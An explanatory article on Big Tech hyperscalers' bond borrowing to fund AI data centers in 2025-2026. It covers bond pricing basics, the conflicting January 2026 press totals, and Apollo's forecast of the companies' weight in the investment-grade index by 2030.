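# Big Tech's borrowing for AI data centers and the bond market fears of January 2026

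## How large companies borrow in the bond market

In 2025 and 2026 the largest American technology companies rapidly built data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and raised a growing share of the money by selling bonds. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle did most of this. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. In January 2026 the Financial Times, the Washington Post, Barron's and other outlets reported on the borrowing and asked whether it endangered bond investors or the wider economy. Much of the disagreement that followed concerns how investors price bonds and which investors end up holding the debt.

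### Why the companies needed outside money

An AI data center is a very large building full of specialized chips, with its own power and cooling equipment. A typical one costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a database the research group compiled from satellite images and building permits. Of that, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to the building, land, labor, and electrical and cooling equipment. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. Epoch AI forecast that the most expensive site in its database, Microsoft's Fairwater, would cost more than $100 billion when complete.

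Spending on long-lived assets of this kind is called capital expenditure, or capex. The data firm FactSet (2026) put the five companies' capex at $95 billion in fiscal 2020 and about $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, and expected more than $690 billion for fiscal 2026. The companies' own guidance for calendar 2026 was higher, at nearly $800 billion, partly because it includes some leased equipment that FactSet's cash figure leaves out. Published figures on this subject often differ, usually because sources count different things. FactSet also put processors and servers at about 60% of capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. The companies assume that this equipment lasts five or six years, so they will have to replace much of it within the decade.

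*Financing the AI boom*, a paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, showed that for most of their history these companies paid for investment with cash from their businesses and carried much less debt than other firms. The usual measure here is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. Companies can use it to repay debt, reward shareholders or save.

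A profitable company can have negative free cash flow. Suppose a company takes in $60 billion of cash from operations and spends $70 billion on servers that will last five years. Its free cash flow is minus $10 billion, but accountants spread the cost of the servers over those five years, so only about $14 billion a year counts against profit. The hyperscalers have been moving towards negative free cash flow. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that their combined cash from operations grew about 23% a year from the spring of 2023 to early 2026, while their capex grew about 70% a year.

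A company in that position can run down its savings, sell new shares or borrow. The five issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020, as Gerut reported in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (2026). New debt equaled 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet.

### What a bond is, and why a profitable company sells one

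A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest, usually a fixed amount called the coupon, and to return the sum borrowed on a set date, called the maturity. Bondholders get nothing extra if the company does well. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a primer from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that in exchange they have a legal claim to their payments, which shareholders lack, and are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy. Some bonds also give the holder a claim on collateral, such as a particular building or machine. Many have no collateral, so the lender relies on the company as a whole.

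Debt costs a company less than equity, meaning money raised from shareholders, mainly because lenders are repaid before shareholders. The cost of equity is the return shareholders expect for bearing the risk that they get nothing. The company is never billed for that return, but its share price falls if it disappoints them. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, put the cost of debt at roughly half that of equity in Quartz's *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story*.

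Tax widens the gap between the cost of equity and the cost of debt, because US companies can subtract interest from their taxable income but not dividends. Tax-reform panels under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama concluded that the tax code favors debt, according to a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing. NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) estimates that advertising companies had a cost of equity of 9.35% and a cost of debt of 5.29% in January 2026. At a tax rate of about 25%, each dollar of interest saves about 25 cents of tax, which lowers the cost of debt to 3.97%. A company gets this saving without delay only if it has taxable profit to subtract the interest from, as the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) points out. The hyperscalers have large profits.

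Borrowing becomes less attractive as a company's debt grows, because lenders ask for higher interest and shareholders, who are paid last, carry more risk and expect a higher return. Alphabet sold shares as well as bonds. In June 2026 it priced an $84.75 billion equity raise, which FactSet called the largest ever by a listed company. At the start of that year, however, Aldasoro and colleagues thought new shares were poorly suited to funding data centers, because AI share prices were volatile and a sale would dilute existing owners.

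They also argued that long-term debt suits long-lived assets because the company can spread the cost over the years it uses them. This holds for the land and buildings but much less well for the chips, which will be obsolete decades before a 40-year bond comes due. Repayment of such a bond therefore depends on the future earnings of Alphabet or Amazon as a whole, including search advertising and online shopping, and very little on the value of a particular data center.

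### Yield, spread and rating

After a company sells a bond, investors trade it among themselves, and its price changes while its coupon stays fixed. A buyer who pays less for the same payments earns a higher return over the bond's remaining life. This return is called the yield, so a bond's yield rises when its price falls. The SEC gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 4% coupon, which yields 4% at a price of $1,000, 5.31% at $900, and 2.84% at $1,100.

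A corporate bond's spread is the difference between its yield and the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which investors treat as free of default risk. It is the extra yield investors get for lending to a company instead of the government. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a corporate bond that yields 5.0% when the matching Treasury yields 4.2% has a spread of 80 basis points. Published averages, such as FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread*, also correct for features like a company's right to repay early.

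The Treasury yield and the spread move for different reasons. Inflation news can push up Treasury yields, which lowers bond prices across the market. A spread widens when investors worry more about the borrower, or when a company sells so many bonds that buyers want a discount. A wider spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect a default.

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's publish letter grades that estimate how likely a borrower is to pay on time. S&P's investment grades run from AAA down through AA and A to BBB, with pluses and minuses in between. The lowest is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and anything below it is high-yield, or junk. Lower-rated companies generally pay wider spreads. If a bond falls below investment grade, investment-grade indexes drop it, and funds that copy those indexes then sell it. Microsoft is rated AAA, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are in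 the AA range. S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July 2026, according to FactSet.

Analysts often judge a borrower first by its leverage ratio, which is its debt divided by one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). In July 2026 FactSet put the ratio at about 1 or below for four of the five hyperscalers and well above that for Oracle. The average for US investment-grade companies was just under 3, according to figures from the fund manager M&G reported by Quartz. One weakness of the ratio is that EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, which is a large and real expense for a company that must replace its chips every five or six years.

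Credit default swaps (CDS), which trade separately from bonds, provide another gauge of a company's credit risk. In a CDS, one investor pays another a yearly fee in exchange for a payout if a named company defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. The buyer doesn't need to own any of the company's bonds, so traders also use CDS to bet that its credit will weaken.

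### How far a bond's price falls

How much a given rise in yield costs the bondholder depends on the bond's duration. FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has the rule of thumb, which in symbols is:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

A ten-year bond with a 5% coupon has a duration of about 8. If its spread rises by 50 basis points and Treasury yields don't change, its yield rises by half a percentage point and its price falls by about 8 × 0.5, or 4%.

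Longer bonds have higher durations because more of their payments lie far in the future, where a change in yield has more years to compound. A 40-year bond with a 5% coupon, trading at face value, has a duration of about 17. Under the rule, the same 50 basis point rise in yield would lower its price by 8.6%. An exact calculation gives about 8%, because the rule treats the relation between price and yield as a straight line when it is actually a curve. Fidelity's *Duration* discusses this curvature, known as convexity. Duration grows slowly beyond 40 years. At the same 5% yield, even a 100-year bond has a duration of just under 20.

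The rule also shows how small the reward for holding a long bond can be compared with the risk. At a spread of 80 basis points, the holder earns 0.8 percentage points a year more than on a Treasury bond. If the bond's duration is 8, a widening of 10 basis points cancels a year of that extra income. If its duration is 17, a widening of less than 5 basis points is enough.

These are losses in market value. An investor who holds the bond to maturity still receives every coupon and the full principal, provided the company pays, but one who has to sell early takes the loss. An investor can therefore believe that Alphabet will never miss a payment and still consider its 40-year bonds a bad purchase.

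### Who buys the bonds

Households own few corporate bonds directly. At the end of March 2026, the largest holders were institutions and foreign investors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*. The Fed's corporate bond total covers more than the market in which the hyperscalers mostly borrow, because it includes junk bonds, bonds backed by pools of loans, and foreign bonds that Americans own.

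| Holder | Holdings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | $4.9 trillion | 29% |
| Insurance companies | $4.8 trillion | 28% |
| Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | $4.0 trillion | 23% |
| Pension funds | $1.6 trillion | 9% |
| All others | $1.8 trillion | 11% |
| Total | $17.2 trillion | 100% |

Life insurers and pension funds want long bonds because they owe annuities and pensions decades from now, and a 30-year bond brings in money on a similar schedule. If the bond's price falls, they can often hold it until it matures. Jason Greenblath, who directs corporate credit research at American Century Investments, told Quartz that insurers and Asian investors were the two big groups of buyers for this kind of debt.

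Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks, added a net $250 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, while life insurers added $218 billion, according to the Federal Reserve. The funds had started the year with less than a third of the insurers' holdings. Many of these funds copy a bond index, which is a list of bonds with a weight for each. The widely used ICE BofA indexes weight each bond by the market value of the amount outstanding, according to notes on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

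A company's weight in a bond index rises when it borrows more, whereas its weight in a stock index rises when investors value it more highly. The US investment-grade market is worth roughly $7 trillion. A company with $35 billion of bonds in an index of that size has a weight of 0.5%, and if it borrows another $35 billion, its weight rises to about 1%. A $10 billion fund that copies the index then has to raise its holding from about $50 million to about $100 million, whatever its manager thinks of the company. Managers who choose their own bonds face weaker pressure to do the same, because clients compare their results with the index. They can hold less than the index weight, which is called being underweight. The North Carolina pension system was underweight the hyperscalers in early 2026 because their spreads were so narrow, its investment chief told Gerut.

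Lending the most to the companies that owe the most has been safer than it sounds. Morningstar, a fund-research firm, tracked the ten largest holdings of a big investment-grade index fund from 2002 to 2017. Of the 45 companies that appeared among them, only two, Sprint and Telecom Italia, later fell to junk. Large borrowers tend to be large businesses, and the banks that arrange a bond sale will not go ahead without enough buyers. This history is somewhat reassuring for holders of hyperscaler debt, but it is weaker evidence about a group of top borrowers who are all spending the money on the same thing, since a disappointment in AI would hurt them all at once.

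## What was reported in January 2026, and how much had been borrowed

Three widely read articles reported on the hyperscalers' borrowing in the second half of January 2026. Barron's, the American investment weekly, published the first on January 16, followed by the Washington Post on January 23 and the Financial Times on January 27. Each relied on different data, so they gave totals of $108.7 billion, $120 billion and $170 billion for what looked like the same borrowing.

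In the Barron's article *AI Bonds Could Devour The Credit Markets*, Vanjani reported that the five hyperscalers had issued more than $120 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2025, about seven times as much as in 2024, and advised readers to avoid these bonds. Vanjani also cited a Bank of America estimate that the borrowing could reach $950 billion over three years, the high end of the bank's range. The bank's analysts expected roughly $140 billion a year and thought the figure might exceed $300 billion, according to Reuters' *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026), published a day before the Barron's article. Two months earlier, the bank had expected about $100 billion for 2026.

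The Post took its numbers from Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm in the same group as the rating agency. Technology companies issued $108.7 billion of corporate bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025, the most in any quarter and about double the quarter before. They issued another $15.5 billion in the first two weeks of January. *Big Tech is taking on more debt than ever* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's article, also includes a warning from Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's, that so much debt for risky ventures could endanger the financial system.

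The Financial Times focused more on the makeup of the bond market, highlighting a forecast by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that hyperscalers would be about half of the ten largest borrowers in the US corporate bond market by 2030. City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026), published a day later on the same subject, gives Morgan Stanley's estimate that hyperscalers and "adjacent sectors" raised $170 billion in the US investment-grade market in 2025, up from $44 billion in 2024, and would raise about $400 billion in 2026. According to NeoFeed (2026), a Brazilian business site, the Financial Times quoted Lauren Wagandt, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, who thought it would probably be bad for bonds to move more closely with stocks. The newspaper also quoted Nathaniel Rosenbaum, a strategist at JPMorgan, who called the new bonds "a net positive"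 for the market's credit ratings because most of the borrowers have very high ones.

On the morning the Financial Times report came out, Tax Research UK's *The biggest shocks of 2026 have yet to happen* (2026) said, "This hardly feels like news." That was partly fair, because most of the bond sales were two or three months old by then, and Bank of America had published its count for 2025 in November. The new material in January was mainly the Moody's record for the fourth quarter and a set of higher forecasts.

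### Was 2025 a record year?

The Post added that, despite the record quarter, technology companies borrowed less in 2025 than in 2021 after adjusting for inflation. It put the 2021 total at $296.6 billion in 2025 dollars. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between those years, so the companies sold about $250 billion of bonds in 2021 before the adjustment.

*Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, a later Fortune article (Ma, 2026), seems to have assigned the $296.6 billion to the wrong year. It gave "nearly $300 billion" as the total for 2025. The Post's wording assigns the amount to 2021, and a sum borrowed in 2025 would not need to be labeled "2025 dollars." The 2025 total in the Moody's data was therefore below $296.6 billion. The Post did not publish that total, so it is unclear whether companies borrowed more in 2025 than in 2021 in unadjusted dollars.

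Other data firms did call 2025 a record. Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) reports that Dealogic, which tracks sales of securities, counted $428.3 billion of bonds from technology companies worldwide by the first week of December. American companies accounted for $341.8 billion of that. By early November, 9fin, a debt-market news service, had already called 2025 the largest year ever, with $186 billion of investment-grade technology bonds in dollars and euros. These comparisons are probably not adjusted for inflation. If so, they don't contradict the Post.

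Investors absorbed this much technology debt in 2021, but that is only mildly reassuring. Interest rates were much lower then, as the Post pointed out, so the same amount of debt cost companies less. The borrowing was also more concentrated in 2025. *2026 Credit Outlook* (Cortese, Bittencourt and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo report behind the Financial Times story, lists the largest issuers of investment-grade bonds in each year. Apple was the highest-ranked technology company in 2021, in seventh place with $20.5 billion. In 2025 Meta came first, with $57.3 billion counting the financing of a data center in Louisiana, and Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon were all in the top 13.

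### The bond sales of autumn 2025

Most of the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2025 came from four sales within eight weeks.

| Company | Date in 2025 | Dollar bonds sold | Investors' orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | September 24 | $18 billion | nearly $88 billion | 4.9 |
| Meta | October 30 | $30 billion | about $125 billion | 4.2 |
| Alphabet | Early November | $17.5 billion | about $90 billion | 5.1 |
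| Amazon | November 17 | $15 billion | about $80 billion | 5.3 |

The cover ratio is investors' orders divided by the amount the company sold. Microsoft, the fifth hyperscaler, stayed out of the market.

Oracle split its sale into six parts, including a rare 40-year bond with a spread of 137 basis points, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Reuters reported that Meta's was the largest investment-grade bond sale on record that did not pay for a merger or acquisition. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025) reports that it came one day after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned that the company would spend even more aggressively on AI. Investors still placed $125 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025).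 The previous record was $120 billion, set in 2018 when the pharmacy chain CVS sold $40 billion of bonds to buy the insurer Aetna.

Alphabet offered maturities from 3 to 50 years. It initially proposed a spread of about 135 basis points on the longest bonds but received so many orders that it could cut the spread to 107, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Amazon had not sold a dollar bond for three years. It sought about $12 billion and sold $15 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*.

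Orders worth four or five times the bonds on offer make demand look stronger than it was, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. The yield a company has to offer is better evidence. The fund manager Janus Henderson estimated that Alphabet and Meta had to offer yields about 10 to 15 basis points above those on their existing bonds, according to a Reuters story carried in Profit, *Jitters over AI spending set to grow*. Spreads on existing bonds also widened from September 1 to November 14, by 48 basis points for Oracle, 15 for Meta and 10 for Alphabet, according to a Bank of America note cited in *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025). A widening of 15 basis points lowers the price of a 40-year bond by roughly 2.5% if Treasury yields don't change.

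Not all of this money was for data centers, so none of the totals in the January articles measures borrowing for AI alone. 9fin expected Alphabet to put some of it towards its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, and an Amazon spokesperson told the Post that Amazon's bonds would also repay older debt. The Moody's figure is especially broad, since it covers technology companies in general. Apple, for example, listed stock buybacks among the uses of its bonds. However, a bond's stated purpose matters less than it seems to, because a company that borrows to buy Wiz and pays for servers with cash ends up with the same debt as one that does the reverse.

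### Why the totals differ

The most common figure for 2025, Bank of America's total of $121 billion for the five hyperscalers, can be rebuilt from the Apollo report's list of issuers. Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds, Oracle $25.8 billion, Alphabet $22.5 billion and Amazon $15 billion, or about $93 billion together. Another $27.3 billion came from Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a separate company set up to own an asset and borrow against it. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital arranged this financing for Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. These five amounts add up to $121 billion, so Microsoft contributed almost nothing to the total.

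Whether to include Beignet is a matter of judgment, because Meta's lease commitments back the SPV's debt even though Meta is not the borrower. There is good reason to include the debt when measuring how much hyperscaler risk investors took on, but it should be left out of a total of what Meta itself owes bondholders.

Totals also vary depending on whether they include bonds sold in euros. Alphabet sold €6.75 billion of bonds in the spring, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $5 Billion and Inaugural €6.75 Billion Offering* (2025), and another €6.5 billion alongside its dollar bonds in November, according to the firm's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025). The November euro bonds are why some articles put that month's sale at $17.5 billion and others at $25 billion. The two euro sales were worth about $15 billion. Adding them to the $93 billion of dollar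 bonds gives $108 billion, which matches the Dealogic total for the five companies in 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last* (2026). BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) also puts the hyperscalers' bond issuance above $100 billion and treats vehicles like Beignet separately. Including both Beignet and the euro bonds would bring the total to about $136 billion.

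Dealogic's $108 billion and Moody's $108.7 billion are similar only by coincidence. Dealogic counted a year of borrowing by five companies, while Moody's counted a single quarter of borrowing by the whole technology industry.

Cortese and colleagues also wrote that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold $90 billion of bonds "in the last three months of 2025", apparently the same quarter as the Moody's record. Their sales in that quarter add up to less. Reuters had reached nearly the same figure in November by adding Oracle's $18 billion, Meta's $30 billion, Alphabet's $25 billion and Amazon's $15 billion. But Reuters was counting sales "since September", and Oracle's sale was in the third quarter. Without Oracle the total is $70 billion, or about $62 billion counting only dollar bonds. The data firm PitchBook counted some $60 billion for the quarter, according to Axios' *Google and Big Tech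 are on a borrowing spree* (2026).

Comparing $90 billion with the Moody's record of $108.7 billion suggests that four companies did more than 80% of the borrowing. But without the September sale, their share is closer to 60%, unless Moody's also counted Beignet, in which case it is still above 80%.

| Whose count | Borrowers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | Hyperscalers | Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $60 billion |
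| Apollo | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | Given as fourth quarter of 2025, but seems to include September | about $90 billion |
| Moody's Analytics | Technology companies | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $108.7 billion |
| Dealogic | Five hyperscalers | 2025 | about $108 billion |
| Bank of America | Five hyperscalers, with Beignet | 2025 | $121 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscalers and adjacent sectors, US investment-grade market | 2025 | $170 billion |
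| Dealogic | Technology companies worldwide | 2025, to the first week of December | $428.3 billion |

The wider totals depend on what counts as a technology company. *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports more than $200 billion of "Big Tech AI" bonds for 2025, but its list of issuers includes American Express and Visa. S&P Global's *Oracle, Broadcom offerings drive YOY surge in IT capital market activity* (2026) reports $162.19 billion of debt for information technology companies in North America. It attributes the year's increase to Oracle and the chipmaker Broadcom and does not mention Meta's larger sale. Its total probably excludes Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, because standard industry classifications place Meta and Alphabet in communications and Amazon in retail.

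The reported growth in borrowing depends on the base period. Bank of America's $121 billion is more than four times the average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Barron's reported a sevenfold increase using 2024 alone as the base, which implies borrowing of about $17 billion that year. The longer average is the fairer comparison because the hyperscalers borrowed unusually little in 2024. Even after the increase, the five companies accounted for only about 6% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2025, up from about 2% in 2023 and 2024, according to the fund manager Vanguard.

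## The view that AI debt will reshape the bond market: Apollo's forecast for 2030

The hyperscalers sold only about 6% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2025, but a bond stays in the market until it matures, so several years of heavy sales add up. The best-known forecast is Apollo's, which the Financial Times highlighted in January. In *2026 Credit Outlook*, Cortese and colleagues predicted that all five hyperscalers would be among the ten largest borrowers in the US investment-grade index by 2030, up from only Oracle in December 2025.

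### Heavy supply and a single bet on AI

Apollo's argument is partly about supply. For several years companies sold fewer bonds than investors wanted, so they could borrow at narrow spreads. The average investment-grade spread fell as low as 72 basis points in 2025. Cortese and colleagues expected AI borrowing and a revival of large mergers, which companies often fund with bonds, to end this shortage. With more bonds to choose from, investors can hold out for higher yields, so Apollo calls 2026 a "buyer's market".

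Proponents of this view cited Morgan Stanley's forecast that sales of new investment-grade bonds would rise from $1.8 trillion in 2025 to $2.25 trillion in 2026. Apollo's *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* lists ten banks' forecasts for 2026. Morgan Stanley's was the highest, and the lowest, about $1.6 trillion, would have been a decline from 2025.

The other part is about diversification, which for a bond fund means spreading its money across industries so that trouble in one does limited damage. Cortese and colleagues argue that this protection is weakening because bonds from an online advertiser, a chipmaker, a cloud company and a data center landlord may all depend on continued spending on AI. They call such a portfolio a "single macro trade", meaning one bet on a broad economic development. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, the chipmaker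 would lose sales and the landlord would lose tenants at about the same time. Cortese and colleagues find the same exposure outside corporate bonds, for example in property loans for buildings that Oracle has agreed to rent.

Apollo's analysts also think that bondholders could lose whether AI succeeds or fails. If AI earns too little, the borrowers become weaker. If it earns more than expected, the companies will probably build even more data centers and sell even more bonds, which also widens spreads. The second outcome is much less harmful, because existing bonds lose some market value but the companies that owe the money become richer. The analysts expected "dispersion, not distress", meaning larger differences between strong and weak borrowers without a wave of defaults.

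### How the forecast works

Apollo's forecast assumes that the five companies will pay for 20% of their capex from 2026 to 2029 with investment-grade bonds, and that the rest of the index will grow by 5% a year. Apollo's *How AI-Related Funding Will Reshape Credit Markets* sets out the same assumptions. In late 2025, analysts' average forecasts of the companies' capex were $581 billion for 2026, $660 billion for 2027, $697 billion for 2028 and $730 billion for 2029. These add up to $2,668 billion, so 20% would be about $534 billion of new bonds.

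Cortese and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20%, but it is near the middle of the range for the five companies' recent bond sales relative to expected capex. The bonds Amazon sold in autumn 2025 equaled 11% of its expected capex for the next twelve months. The figure was 21% for Alphabet, 29% for Meta and 47% for Oracle, while Microsoft sold none.

Alphabet's case shows how the calculation works. Apollo doesn't give the size of the index, but the US corporate bond market was worth about $9 trillion, according to Reuters' *DoubleLine wary of AI funding wave* (2025), and that size fits Apollo's results. The steps are then:

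- Alphabet starts with 0.3% of the index, or about $27 billion of bonds.
- Analysts expected it to spend $566 billion on capex over the four years. Borrowing 20% of that adds $113 billion, for a total of $140 billion.
- The bonds of all companies other than the five grow from about $8.7 trillion to $10.6 trillion. The five companies' bonds grow from $270 billion to about $800 billion, so the whole index reaches $11.4 trillion.
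- Alphabet's $140 billion is 1.2% of $11.4 trillion.

This matches Apollo's figure and moves Alphabet from 67th place to 8th. For each of the other four companies, the same method gives a weight within about 0.1 percentage points of Apollo's.

| Borrower | Rank, December 2025 | Weight, December 2025 | Forecast rank, 2030 | Forecast weight, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15 | 0.7% | 3 | 1.6% |
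| Meta | 17 | 0.6% | 5 | 1.4% |
| Microsoft | 42 | 0.4% | 6 | 1.4% |
| Oracle | 7 | 1.0% | 7 | 1.2% |
| Alphabet | 67 | 0.3% | 8 | 1.2% |
| All five | | 3.0% | | 6.8% |
| Six large US banks | | 8.8% | | 8.4% |

### Would the five companies dominate the market?

Apollo's forecast would give five Big Tech companies 6.8% of a bond index, still less than the share held by the six large banks. These weights don't support City AM's report that the forecast was a sign Big Tech would become "the dominant force" in the US corporate bond market, though the rankings give that impression.

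Rankings exaggerate the change because most of the hundreds of companies in the index have tiny weights, so a modest amount of borrowing can move a company past dozens of others. According to *Credit Opportunities in 2026* (Cortese, 2025), Alphabet was only the 212th largest borrower in early 2025. It climbed to 67th by December after selling $22.5 billion of dollar bonds. Under Apollo's assumptions, climbing another 59 places would take five times as much borrowing.

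The index as a whole does not become much more concentrated either. The ten largest borrowers made up 12.6% of it in December 2025, and the ten largest in Apollo's forecast make up 14.1%. By contrast, *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market* (Versey, 2026) puts the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 at about 39%. Apollo's analysts themselves use "dominate" loosely. In Apollo's *Hyperscalers Changing Their Capital Structure*, a chart title describes the index as one that financial companies "still dominate," and the financial companies in the chart are six big banks.

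Versey, the chief executive of the fund manager Aviva Investors, nonetheless wants either a limit on any one borrower's share of a bond index or active management, which firms like Aviva Investors sell. The worry is that passive funds, which copy an index, buy new bonds with little regard to price. Bloomberg's *AI-Driven Debt Binge Threatens to Disrupt Passive Credit Funds* (2026) reports that these funds will buy a growing share of Big Tech's deals. But even a 2% limit would affect no borrower in Apollo's 2030 index, because the largest, JPMorgan Chase, makes up only 1.8%.

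The weights understate the hyperscalers' importance in one respect, as Cortese and colleagues point out, because these companies sell unusually long bonds. Their bonds have an average duration of 8.4 years, compared with 6.4 for the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*, which summarizes a November 2026 Reuters column by Altaf Kassam. If that difference lasts, bonds with a weight of 6.8% in 2030 would account for about 9% of the index's sensitivity to interest rates. The effect on the average bondholder is still small, since the five companies' longer bonds raised the duration of the whole index by only about a tenth of a year.

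### How much depends on the assumptions

Apollo's result is sensitive to how much the companies spend and how much of that they borrow, both of which were uncertain in January 2026. The capex forecasts were soon out of date. By the end of July, analysts expected the five companies to spend $777 billion in 2026, $1.08 trillion in 2027, $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. These add up to about $4.2 trillion, 57% more than the total Apollo used.

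The table below repeats the calculation for both sets of capex forecasts, again starting from a $9 trillion index. The 20% case under the older forecasts comes to 7.0% here, compared with 6.8% in Apollo's version. The gap is probably due to rounding and small differences in method.

| Share of capex paid for with bonds | New bonds, 2025 capex forecasts | Five companies' weight | New bonds, July 2026 capex forecasts | Five companies' weight |
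|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $267 billion | 4.8% | $420 billion | 6.1% |
| 20% | $534 billion | 7.0% | $839 billion | 9.5% |
| 40% | $1,067 billion | 11.2% | $1,679 billion | 15.5% |

With 10% and the older capex forecasts, the headline prediction fails. Amazon and Oracle would be in the top ten and Meta would be on the edge, but Microsoft and Alphabet would probably miss it. With 40%, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would be the top four, ahead of every bank. The growth of the rest of the index matters much less. If it were 3% a year instead of 5%, the five companies' weight in Apollo's own case would rise only from 7.0% to 7.6%.

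The point at which the five companies together outweigh the six large banks is a more meaningful threshold than the top ten. Under the older forecasts, the companies would have to fund about 26% of their capex with bonds to outweigh the banks by 2030. Under the July 2026 forecasts, about 17% would be enough, which is less than Apollo assumed. According to Vanguard's figures, the companies had already sold bonds worth 17% of that year's expected capex by the end of July, although some of that money replaced older debt. This supports Quartz's (2026) claim that the five were on track to rival the six banks.

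The 40% case is harder to judge. JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that data centers would need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). That is $300 billion a year, compared with about $133 billion in Apollo's forecast. By June 2026 the bank had raised its estimate to more than $2.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), or $420 billion a year, the same pace as the 40% case with the higher capex. But the new estimate seems to include every highly rated company that borrows for data centers. The five hyperscalers would account for only part of it, so 15.5% is better read as a high estimate of their weight than as a likely one.

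### How much of the market is AI debt already?

Published estimates of AI's share of the bond market range from under 5% to more than 14%, mostly because analysts count different companies.

| Who measured | Borrowers counted | Market | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 75 companies with close ties to AI | JPMorgan US Liquid Index | October 2025 | 14% |
| JPMorgan | AI and data center companies | JPMorgan US Liquid Index | January 2026 | 14.5% |
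| Apollo | Five hyperscalers | US investment-grade index | August 2026 | 4.8% |
| bfinance, an investment consultancy | Five hyperscalers | Bloomberg US Corporate Index | November 2026 | 4.85% |
| ICE, an index provider | All technology companies | Global corporate and high-yield index | October 2026 | about 4.5% |

JPMorgan's list includes technology companies, electric utilities and makers of industrial equipment. It has Oracle on it, but also Apple and the utility Duke Energy, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). Only a very severe failure of AI would stop Apple from selling phones or Duke Energy from collecting electricity bills. The bank's figure therefore measures how much debt has some connection to AI, and overstates how much depends on AI for repayment.

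AI companies already made up 11.5% of the index in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so their share had grown by only 2.5 percentage points in five years to reach 14%. Most of that share was debt from companies that had borrowed heavily for other reasons. JPMorgan expects the share to exceed 20% by 2030, according to City AM, which would be a much faster increase.

JPMorgan's analysts found that AI had overtaken US banks, which had 11.7% of the index. But in the Bloomberg index, technology was only about half the size of banking in August 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*. The two findings are compatible because JPMorgan combined companies from several industries and compared them with US banks alone, while Bloomberg compared one industry with another and probably included foreign banks that borrow in dollars.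 Preston Peacock, who runs ICE's index business, told Chief Investment Officer that AI borrowing was far from the level at which investors would need to rethink corporate bonds. However, ICE's 4.5% is a share of a global index, and dollar bonds from American companies make up more of a US fund's holdings than of that index.

Apollo's estimate rose during 2026. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* (2026) that the five companies had grown from 2.7% of the index in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026 and could approach 10% by 2030. These figures suggest that the companies had completed almost half of the forecast rise from 3.0% to 6.8% in eight months, and that Apollo had to raise its forecast by about three percentage points.

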